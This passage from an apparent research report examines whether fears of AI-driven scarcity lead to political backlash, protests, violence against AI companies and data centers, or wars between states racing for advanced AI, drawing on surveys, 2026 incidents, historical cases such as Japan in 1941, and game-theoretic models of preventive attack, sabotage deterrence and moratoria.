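Most of the reactions described so far are distrust of democracy, withdrawal from politics and a wish for protection, none of which requires hatred of outsiders. But researchers have seldom asked about outsiders when studying expected job loss from AI. Battiston and colleagues, for example, let participants choose among nine policies, including a tax on robots, a universal income and the breakup of large technology companies, but none of the nine was a limit on immigration.

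Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) did include immigration in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, and found a connection. In November 2023 they asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians what would happen to profits, prices, wages and jobs when a company adopted AI, then grouped people whose answers were similar. The largest group, 37.5 percent, expected AI to replace workers and benefit only companies. Another 33.5 percent expected it to make workers better at their jobs, 17 percent were unsure, and 12 percent thought it would make little difference. Participants could then choose up to three of ten policies to deal with harm from new technology.

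People who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to favor taxing AI, regulating it, and reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers, than people who expected AI to help workers. This looks like zero-sum thinking, since both machines and immigrants can appear to compete for a fixed number of jobs. Reducing low-skilled immigration would do little for an office worker whose tasks an AI system can do.

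The link does not show that fear of AI turned anyone against immigrants. In the United States, people who expected replacement were also more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, so many may have opposed immigration before they feared AI. In Canada, they were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party. People who expected replacement were also less likely to favor restricting trade than people who expected AI to help workers, which is hard to reconcile with general hostility to foreigners. In all four groups, the most popular policies were regulating AI and retraining workers.

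The evidence therefore suggests that people respond with distrust and demands for protection more than with hostility to outsiders. The evidence for this is not strong, because only one of these studies gave people a real chance to express such hostility. A better test would randomly give some workers a credible forecast about their occupation, then measure their views on immigrants as well as on AI companies and the government. Since few people would admit to hatred in a survey, the test should also include a choice with a cost, such as dividing money between a citizen and an immigrant.

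### From opinions to action

People do much less than they say they will. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, about 43 percent of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3 percent of participants signed it, even though doing so took a few clicks. Some may have lost interest because the link came at the end of the survey. The gap between intention and action would presumably be even larger for joining a strike or a riot.

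Violence may hardly depend on average opinion. If one adult in 10,000 were prepared to attack someone over AI, a country with 50 million adults would have 5,000 such people. A survey of 11,418 people would probably include only one or two, and they would be unlikely to admit it. Surveys can show how many people might sympathize with an attack or a protest, but records of what people have done are better evidence of who will act.

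These studies also describe people who expect to lose from a change that has so far been fairly slow. A faster change could alter the results. If firms began dismissing experienced workers in large numbers, those workers would know one another and could organize, unlike graduates who have not been hired. Workers who now worry mainly about others would have to worry about themselves. Political parties would have less reason to wait, because it would be clearer which voters were losing.

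Average effects measured in calm times may not predict how the people most affected would react. Battiston and colleagues found that political messages moved people toward the middle across the whole sample, but made opinion more polarized among people who were not in work, education or training and among those in occupations highly exposed to AI. These subgroup results are less certain than the main ones, but rapid job loss would make both groups larger.

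## Protest and violence over AI so far

During 2026, opposition to AI produced marches, crowded public hearings, broken windows, a mass arrest and an alleged attempt to kill the head of an AI company. The people involved had different fears, including human extinction and higher electricity bills, though journalists often describe the events as a single backlash. Only some of the events had anything to do with scarcity.

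### Fear of extinction

Early on April 10, a firebomb set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texan of throwing it. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found a document on him that called for killing the heads of AI companies and for others to join his movement.

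These accusations have not been proven. The man has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for August 19. Federal prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism only if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

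*Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (OPB, 2026) reports that, according to the federal complaint, the suspect wrote about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Prosecutors do not describe fear of poverty as his motive. He worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college (Newsday, 2026), so he may not have had much money, but nothing in these accounts suggests that he blamed AI for that.

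In Henson's theory, attackers gain food or land from their victims, and killing an executive would have gained this man neither. Someone who accepts the theory could reply that extinction is the bleakest prospect of all, but if "scarcity" covered every threat to life, almost any violence would confirm the theory. The allegations fit better with Wolfowicz and colleagues' finding that support for violence is linked more closely to a perceived threat to one's group than to low income.

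The man's public defender, however, said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that she also accused prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into one of attempted murder for political gain. If she is right about the psychosis, his beliefs about AI may explain his choice of target better than they explain why he attacked anyone.

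There is good evidence of only one attack on Altman's home that April, though people sometimes speak of two. Two days after the fire, police arrested two people over a possible gunshot nearby, and the charge was negligent discharge of a gun. OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target.

### Fear for electricity, water and land

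Disputes over data centers, which house the computers that run AI, fit the claim about scarcity much better. These centers use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water, and they need land that people nearby may want for something else. In *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes in the United States, found that most opponents had local concerns, commonly higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. All of these except noise are concerns about things that people could have less of.

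One resident quoted by Fortune (2026) expected the utility's customers, not the developer, to pay for infrastructure improvements. Whether that happens depends on how regulators divide the cost, so the fear may be reasonable in one state and mistaken in another. If a utility spends $500 million on new power lines and recovers it from a million households over 20 years, each household pays $25 a year, ignoring interest. If the data center has to cover 80 percent of the cost, each household pays $5 a year.

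Residents usually object before a data center is built and before their bills go up, so they are reacting to an expected loss. For most households, that loss would be small and would not seriously reduce their standard of living. Even so, the residents go through most of the steps from fear to violence. They expect a loss, blame a particular company, and organize. Nearly all of them stop short of violence because they can take their complaint to a council or planning board with the power to reject the project.

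Local opposition has often blocked or delayed data center projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 such projects between January and March. The table compares that quarter with earlier figures. The value for 2025 comes from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026), and the last two counts of groups come from Fortune.

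| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two years covered by the earlier report | $64 billion | At least 142, in 24 states |
| 2025 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | About $130 billion | 833, in 49 states |

These figures overstate what opponents have stopped for good. "Blocked or delayed" combines canceled projects with projects that may open a year late. In the earlier report, which separated the two, only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked. Each project is valued at what its developer planned to spend, and a few very large projects can make up most of the total. The 75 projects in early 2026 averaged about $1.7 billion each.

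The number of groups is also hard to interpret, because a group might have five members or 5,000, and a more thorough search will find more groups. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, which is not itself a campaign group, belongs to 10a Labs, a firm that does AI research and tests AI systems for weaknesses.

Data Center Watch describes the increase as a lasting change, partly because communities have learned how to fight these projects. One quarter is too short to show that. Many state legislatures meet early in the year, so disputes may peak in those months. Developers have also been proposing more data centers, and if they propose twice as many, opponents could block twice as many without becoming more hostile. The share of proposed projects that fail would be a better measure than the number that fail.

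In *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) report that local officials have received threats in disputes over data centers and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. In *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, Wilkins (2026) puts the number of arrests in the scores. A threat against an official is an attempt to frighten someone out of a decision and could be a step toward violence, while an arrest at a meeting may mean only that someone refused to stop talking or to leave the room. Counts of incidents should therefore separate threats from arrests, and should not treat either an arrest or a reported threat as a conviction.

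### Protests with several causes

The largest mass arrest took place in Amsterdam on November 6, when protesters occupied the construction site of a data center that Microsoft will lease. Some climbed a crane and others clashed with police. *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026) reports that police detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing. *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* (Tom's Hardware) reports that, according to police, some protesters had entered the site violently and officers found damage and suspected stolen goods.

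The protesters had different aims. A spokesman for Geef Tegengas, the climate and justice group that organized the protest, said that nobody needed the center and that it would serve only warfare, surveillance and worthless AI-generated content. Pro-Palestinian activists also took part. Microsoft has acknowledged selling software to the Israeli military (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*). Neither news report lists jobs among the protesters' reasons.

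Electricity was also a concern. Gore-Langton cites a Dutch newspaper's report that the center will use as much power in a year as the whole of Amsterdam. That seems too high, since a 78-megawatt site running nonstop would use about 0.7 terawatt-hours a year, which is low for a large city and its businesses. But people who believe there will be a shortage respond to it even if the estimate is wrong. Critics also say that the developer got around a national ban on very large data centers by presenting the project as three smaller ones. Someone who believes this has less reason to trust the planning system, and so to rely on lawful objections.

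The occupation was part of two days of protests planned in 15 European countries. Most of the protests Corder and Naishadham describe were small and peaceful. About a dozen people gathered outside a data center near Berlin, and around 100 outside the Polish parliament. A month earlier, more than 1,000 people had marched in Milan to demand a halt to new projects.

The motive for an attack in Montreal is unclear. Late on September 15, vandals smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the offices of Mila, an AI research institute, hours before a large AI conference that Mila had helped organize. Police believe about ten people took part, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). They arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby and, Wilkins reports, later released her without conditions. Wilkins's headline uses the word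 "ransacked" for what protesters did to a laboratory, but police described broken windows and painted walls. One slogan read "burn the data centers", without a reason.

### The missing fear of lost jobs

About two-thirds of people in some rich countries expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but fear of losing work is not a documented motive in any of these incidents. The farm laborers of 1830, by contrast, attacked the machines that were taking their winter work.

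Part of the explanation may be that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale. Another part is probably that opponents of data centers can organize more easily. People who live near a proposed data center already know some of their neighbors, and they have a building to object to and a date on which officials will vote. A graduate who cannot find a first job has no comparable group, target or deadline. More people have come together over a modest rise in electricity bills than over the possible loss of a career, which supports Tilly's view that the ability to organize matters more than the strength of a grievance.

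But people may also have reasons they don't state. A planning board can reject a data center because of its water use but usually not because AI might replace accountants. An accountant worried about her job could therefore join a campaign and talk only about water. Researchers could test this by asking campaign members whether they expect AI to affect their own work, then comparing their answers with those of neighbors who live equally close to the site but did not join.

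### Desperation and opposing camps

Predictions about AI may push some people toward violence. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports that experts think describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. This is plausible, because a person who expects great harm and hears that no vote or law can prevent it may decide that lawful protest is pointless.

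Granulo and colleagues' experiments suggest that the same belief could also lead people to give up. Most people may react this way, while a very small number turn to violence. If desperation is the danger, successful campaigns against data centers should reduce it by showing that ordinary people can stop or slow at least some projects. The 2026 US midterm elections may have had a similar effect, since many of the Democrats who won had promised to restrict data centers.

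The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI without much resistance. People act on their interpretation of a situation, even when it is wrong. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail.

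Jedlička expects mobilization over AI to provoke countermobilization. Opponents of AI could then face a rival camp of people who depend on it, for instance to run a business or for medical advice or company. A proposal to shut down AI systems would threaten these people too, so both camps could be acting out of fear of loss. The argument is speculative, and Jedlička uses historical comparisons to illustrate it rather than prove it. So far, opponents of AI are much easier to find than a popular movement defending it.

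### Why a few cases prove little

Serious attacks are so rare that their number can jump by chance. Suppose that attacks on AI companies happen independently, at an average of two a year. Four or more would then happen in about one year in seven, even if public feeling had not changed. The number of reported attacks can also rise because news coverage changes. After the attack on Altman's home, editors had more reason to cover broken windows at an AI institute, which might have been only local news a year earlier.

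Establishing a cause is even harder. If two-thirds of the population expects AI to destroy jobs, about two-thirds of attackers would expect it too, even if the belief had nothing to do with their attacks. To show that the belief contributes to attacks, researchers would have to find it more often among attackers than among similar people who attacked nobody. They can't make that comparison with only one defendant, whose state of mind is itself in dispute.

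### Signs of organized conflict

A change in the kind of incidents would therefore be more informative than a small rise in their number. The table lists some differences to look for.

| What to observe | Scattered acts | Organized conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Individuals, or groups that act once | The same groups attack repeatedly and recruit |
| Established organizations | They condemn violence | Some unions, parties or movements excuse or fund it |
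| Participants | Neighbors and activists | Many displaced workers who demand their jobs or income back |
| Targets | Buildings and a few well-known executives | Ordinary employees, officials, or outsiders such as immigrants |
| Supporters of AI | They lobby and vote | Some form groups that attack opponents |

The second row may matter most, because existing organizations can take advantage of hard times, as armed groups did in Colombia and far-right parties did in the 1930s. Amsterdam is a small-scale example of existing movements supplying people and experience to a protest over AI, though it mainly involved trespass, not armed force.

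A growing number of opposition groups is not a warning sign in itself, since a group that wins at a hearing has little reason to turn to threats or violence. It would be more worrying if the number of groups kept rising while the share of projects they stopped fell, especially if threats against officials also rose. This would suggest that more people were organizing as lawful opposition was ceasing to work.

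## Wars between states, and the race for advanced AI

Governments already have armies, so a government that fears a shortage can go to war without first having to recruit and organize people, as displaced workers would. A few leaders make the decision, and records sometimes survive of the fears they discussed with each other. Wars between states can therefore provide more direct evidence about expected losses than droughts or election results.

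### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is probably the clearest case of leaders starting a war because they expected to run out of a resource. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had very little oil of its own. It bought about four-fifths of its supply from the United States and much of the rest from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

In 1940, the United States began restricting exports to Japan, first of aviation fuel and the best scrap iron. In July 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, closer to the Dutch oil fields, and President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch authorities took similar measures. Japan could no longer pay for American oil, and shipments stopped. Historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted a complete embargo or whether officials below him turned the freeze into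 one.

Every month of delay now used up oil that Japan could not replace. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told Emperor Hirohito that stocks would last two years, or a year and a half if Japan went to war. In September, Japan's leaders agreed to prepare for war while they kept negotiating. The United States wanted Japan to leave China, which the army refused to do.

At a meeting on November 5, officials presented a forecast of how much oil Japan would have if it seized the Dutch fields. *Japan's Decision for War* (1967), translated by the political scientist Nobutaka Ike, contains the records of that meeting. Japan had 8.4 million kiloliters in stock and wanted to keep 1.5 million in reserve. The table shows the forecast in millions of kiloliters.

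| Year of war | New supply | Part of it from captured fields | Expected use | Left above the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.6 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

At the end of the second year, Japan would have had only about 11 days' supply of oil above its reserve. Without the captured fields, by the same figures, it would have been down to the reserve midway through that year. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned that if Japan did nothing, the military would have no oil in two years and its ships would stop moving. The leaders set a deadline for diplomacy, made the final decision for war on December 1, and attacked Pearl Harbor six days later to keep the American fleet from interfering while Japan took the oil. Japan captured the fields within months, but American submarines later sank so many tankers that almost no oil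 reached Japan by 1945.

Japan was running out of oil, and it also expected to fall further behind the United States at sea. Its fleet was about 70 percent as large as the American fleet in late 1941, and its planners expected this to fall to about 30 percent by 1944 because the United States was building so many ships. They faced the kind of large, rapid loss of power that Fearon describes in his account of preventive war.

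But Japan could probably have had American oil again if it had given up its conquests. Its leaders feared scarcity, but they also refused to withdraw. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the conquests partly to officers who had concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a country dependent on imports could not win a long war. Their fear of dependence led to expansion, which led to the embargo, which produced the shortage they had feared.

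### Land, food and Nazi Germany

In *Black Earth* (2015), the historian Timothy Snyder puts fear of scarcity at the center of Adolf Hitler's thinking. In Snyder's account, Hitler saw history as a struggle between races for limited land and dismissed the idea that better farming could feed a growing population. Hundreds of thousands of German civilians had died during the British blockade in the First World War, which made the fear easy to believe. Hitler planned to seize the farmland of Ukraine. In May 1941, German officials preparing to invade the Soviet Union noted that tens of millions of people would starve if Germany took the food it wanted.

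Germany grew more than four-fifths of its own food when Hitler made these plans, so it was not starving. Snyder points out that Hitler also wanted Germans to live as well as Americans, which is closer to relative deprivation than to a fear of hunger. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), takes the shortage of land more seriously and argues that Hitler saw conquest as the only way to compete with the United States. But West Germany became far richer after the war with much less land, so conquest was not the only way.

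Critics object that Snyder's account attributes the Holocaust too much to worries about land and food. In the summer of 1944, while losing the war, Germany deported more than 1,500 Jews from the island of Rhodes to Auschwitz. This gained it no farmland and used transport that the army needed. Hatred of Jews explains such actions much better than fear of scarcity does. Snyder also argues that the killing was worst where invaders had destroyed the state and its protections. Fear of scarcity therefore helps explain Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union more than its murder of Jews across Europe.

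### Trade that leaders expect to lose

Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade makes countries more peaceful. Liberals argue that it does because war would interrupt profitable business. Realists reply that a country that depends on foreign oil or food has a reason to seize it. The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that either side can be right, because dependence gives leaders a reason to keep the peace when they expect trade to continue and a reason to fight when they expect to be cut off.

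Suppose that trade is worth 10 a year to a country, and that being cut off would cost it 20 because its factories have come to rely on imports. If its leaders see a 90 percent chance that trade will continue, they expect

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If they see only a 30 percent chance, they expect 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, or −11. A war worth −5 would be worse than peace in the first case but better in the second, even though the country trades the same amount in both. A country with less at stake, gaining 2 from trade and losing 4 if cut off, would expect −2.2 at the same 30 percent chance and would stay at peace.

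This helps explain why heavy trade between Germany and its rivals did not prevent war in 1914. It also suggests that a threat to cut off supplies can be dangerous even if nobody carries it out, while a believable promise of access, such as western Europe's postwar pooling of coal and steel, can calm a rival. The theory is hard to test because leaders who want a war for other reasons have an incentive to complain that foreigners are strangling their country, so historians can find such complaints before many wars. And when leaders expect an embargo because they plan to invade someone, fear of the embargo can't be the whole reason for the invasion.

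### Shortages that did not lead to war

Japan's decision shows that fear of a shortage can contribute to a war, but not how often it does. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding examined a century of conflicts between states and found that countries do not start major wars to take oil. Invasion is expensive, and the conqueror then has to occupy hostile territory, face retaliation from other countries, and persuade oil companies to invest there. Buying oil is usually cheaper. She treats Japan's seizure of the Dutch oil fields as part of a struggle that had begun for other reasons.

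Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 looks like the best counterexample, since Iraq was deeply in debt and accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil. Meierding argues that Saddam Hussein also believed the United States was trying to bring down his government. On this account, he invaded partly because he feared losing power, and oil was a way to keep it. Whether the invasion counts as a war for oil depends on how large a part other motives can play in such a war.

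The oil crisis of 1973 is an example of restraint. Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and the price roughly quadrupled. American officials discussed seizing oil fields, but the government negotiated and the embargo ended within months.

Countries have mostly cooperated over rivers that cross borders, though such rivers seem even more likely to cause wars because a country upstream can take water that others need to live. Aaron Wolf, Shira Yoffe and Mark Giordano (2003), in *International Waters*, collected 1,831 interactions between countries over shared water from 1948 to 1999. About 67 percent were cooperative and 28 percent were hostile. Only 37 involved acute violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and its neighbors. Over the same period, countries signed 157 water treaties.

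Averages can mislead, because one war may do more harm than many agreements do good, and the agreements may have been over easy matters. But Wolf and colleagues also looked at where disputes were worst, and found that dry climate mattered less than they had expected. Tension was greater where conditions changed faster than institutions could adapt, for example when a country built a large dam and had no treaty with its neighbors. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 survived several wars between India and Pakistan before India suspended it in 2025. If the same is true of resources other than water, a sudden change may be more dangerous when there are no agreed rules than a severe shortage that is managed under a treaty.

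### A lead as the scarce good

In a race for advanced AI, the scarce good would be a lasting lead in power, because two countries cannot both be ahead even if both become richer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that rapid growth could largely end scarcity as a source of conflict, but that fear of a rival pulling ahead could make war more likely.

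Most of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some writers expect the first country to develop either one to gain overwhelming military power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that this belief gives countries a reason to race but also gives their rivals a reason to attack. If winning the race would let the United States disarm China, for example, Chinese leaders could not safely let it win. They would have less reason to attack if they didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the American project, or thought they could win the race themselves.

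The advantage does not have to be real to cause conflict, because leaders act on what they expect. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, argues that leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI matter more for stability than the actual pace. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some evidence from a crisis exercise. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures. But people already inclined to act aggressively may also have been more inclined to believe in the advantage, and participants did not have to live with the consequences of their recommendations.

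The idea of an attack has entered public debate. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington research group CNAS, urges the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026) reported this proposal under a headline about striking Chinese data centers, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. An exercise is far short of a plan to attack, and it may even convince officials that an attack would fail. But Chinese leaders could read the headline and conclude that they have less time than they thought.

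### Would the advantage be decisive?

Fearon's theory explains why a declining state might attack, but he doubts that AGI would cause the kind of decline that makes attack worthwhile. In another chapter of the same collection, he argues that a country with nuclear weapons would remain extremely dangerous to invade or blackmail, even for a country with much better AI. The attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon on the first attempt, without being able to test the strike beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, or even smuggle them into the attacker's cities. Fearon therefore sees no justification for attacking a rival's AI program.

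The opposite view is easiest to see in a model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to deploy AGI. In the standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage if it does retaliate, and I is the cost of making the attempt. If π is 0.8, I is 2 and D is 100, victory must be worth more than 27.5. If D rises to 1,000, it must be worth more than 252.5. The threat of destruction discourages attack.

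In the model's AGI race, the dangerous move is to deploy a system that might cause a disaster. Holding back does not reduce the danger, because the rival will deploy its own system anyway, and the loser cannot retaliate. A state therefore faces the same harm from a disaster whether or not it waits, so it would deploy however large that harm, D, might be.

This result follows from the assumptions. If Fearon is right, the loser still has nuclear weapons and can retaliate. If the rival might also hold back, waiting does reduce the danger. But war could still break out even if Fearon is right. Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

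### How likely is an attack?

The most careful study of this question so far is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes its four variables, which in simpler words are:

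- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including demands it might make once it is stronger

An attack would look sensible only if all four factors favored it. Leaders who expected to lose a great deal of power, but thought an attack would delay the rival by only six months, would have little reason to risk it. If AI spread slowly through the economy and armed forces, a country that was behind would have time to catch up. The danger would be greatest if leaders expected explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lead that would last.

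Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios for how such pressures could lead to war and concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. They think states are more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Their variables suggest why the country in the lead might be the more likely attacker. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might have new weapons that made an attack easier and more effective. A country that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent before anyone knew whether the technology would work. It might also have a better option than attacking. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies go first, steal or copy their work, and try to put it to better use.

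The history of nuclear weapons is a partial test of whether governments will attack to stop a rival from gaining a powerful technology. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans favored attacking the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, but the government did not. In the early 1960s, the US government considered attacking China's nuclear program and decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither attack led to a full-scale war. These cases suggest that governments are more willing to attack a weak country's program than a great power's. But there are few such cases, and leaders who expected AGI to give a rival permanent control might take risks that American presidents refused to take to stop rivals from getting nuclear weapons.

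Japan's case supports the claim that leaders may choose a very risky war over a rapid decline, but it doesn't show whether AI would cause such a decline. Japanese officials could measure their oil and estimate when it would run out, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. This uncertainty could make leaders hesitate, or it could lead each of two governments to believe it was about to lose.

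Copeland's theory applies more directly to computer chips. Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. On this theory, a moderate restriction that China expected to be permanent could be more dangerous than a severe one it expected to end. But a captured chip factory, like a captured data center, would be hard to keep running.

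### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could prevent any country from seeking total dominance through AI. They call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. If a country made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, beginning with limited measures and escalating if necessary. To keep the arrangement stable, the three recommend clear rules about escalation, more openness about what data centers are used for, and building those centers far from cities.

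RAND researchers have raised several objections, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) and later in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The later essay argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Governments would also need very reliable intelligence to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which they should act, because a dangerously capable AI model, unlike a nuclear explosion, may be hard to distinguish from what came before it.

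Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that developers may eventually be able to train advanced AI without large data centers, which would leave fewer targets to threaten. They see some advantage in the proposal, since countries that slowed each other down would not be racing. But if limited sabotage failed, a government might consider firing missiles at a data center in a country with nuclear weapons.

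AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to critics that a country seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve a balance. This is a reasonable moral argument, but deterrence depends on what the other side believes. A government that thinks it is developing medicines and better software may regard sabotage as an unprovoked attack. Deterrence also requires the rival to take superintelligence seriously. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that current methods will lead to it.

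### Making attacks pointless

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three groups. A government can protect its AI projects so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival so that peace looks better than attack. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which may be hard to prove after a cyberattack or covert sabotage. Reassurance, for example by sharing technology, works only if the rival believes the sharing will continue.

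*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to rely mainly on protection, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defenses against new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. The aim is to ensure that the country could survive whatever happened, rather than to win the race or slow it down, much as secure nuclear forces would have allowed either superpower to survive a first strike during the Cold War. A government that expected to survive losing the race would have less reason to attack the leading country.

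This conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. If both countries spread their computers across many protected sites, neither could stop the other from seeking superintelligence. The choice depends on whether an attack on an AI project is more dangerous than the project itself. Building defenses could also be risky in the short term, because a rival that expected to lose its ability to attack might attack while it still could.

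### When a pause would serve both sides

If leaders fear superintelligence itself enough, they may prefer that nobody builds it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model a game between two states to work out when a moratorium would be in each state's interest. A state can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its system safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose C.

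A simplified version shows how the result depends on C. Suppose that the states are evenly matched, that losing is worth nothing, and that a state that races alone wins nine times in ten. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. Racing against a state that pauses is worth

0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This is less than 0.5 when C is more than about 2. By a similar calculation, C must be more than about 22 for pausing to be worthwhile even against a state that races.

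| Cost of a catastrophe, if victory is worth 1 | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 2 | Race | Race |
| About 2 to 22 | Pause | Race |
| More than about 22 | Pause | Pause |

In the middle row, both states would be better off if both paused, but each will race if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues also describe an unequal race in which the leading state pauses because its lead allows it to, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a partly similar result. In its simplest model, the United States and China sabotage each other even though both would gain more by cooperating, but adding shared risks such as misuse or loss of control could make cooperation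 possible.

These models show what sensible leaders would do given particular values, but nobody knows the true values. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of researchers, whose estimates vary widely. They argue that leaders' estimates of C are probably rising, and cite warnings from experts and polls in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe. Two members of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. We also can't infer from public concern what Chinese or American leaders privately believe, and a leader who thinks the danger is small will race regardless of public opinion.

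Even leaders who wanted a pause would need to know that the other side was keeping it. Katzke and Futerman think verification is possible because a project to build superintelligence would look different from ordinary AI development. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more doubtful because military and civilian AI often look the same and inspectors would have to see a lot of secret work. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military systems recognizable. According to CNAS, the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to set up talks on AI.

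## Policies that have reduced conflict over scarcity

If expected loss makes people more likely to fight, policies that make losses smaller or less frightening should reduce conflict. Researchers have measured how several such policies affected revolts, recruitment and votes, but they have rarely measured the effect on fear.

### Insurance against bad harvests

In 2006, India began guaranteeing rural households 100 days of work a year on public projects, at the minimum wage. Much of the country's farming depends on the summer monsoon. Fetzer estimates in *Non-Technical Summary* that farm output changes by 0.45 percent for every 1 percent change in monsoon rain, so a monsoon 20 percent below normal would reduce output by about 9 percent. Before the guarantee, poor monsoons led to lower farm wages and more insurgent violence, but both links disappeared after it began.

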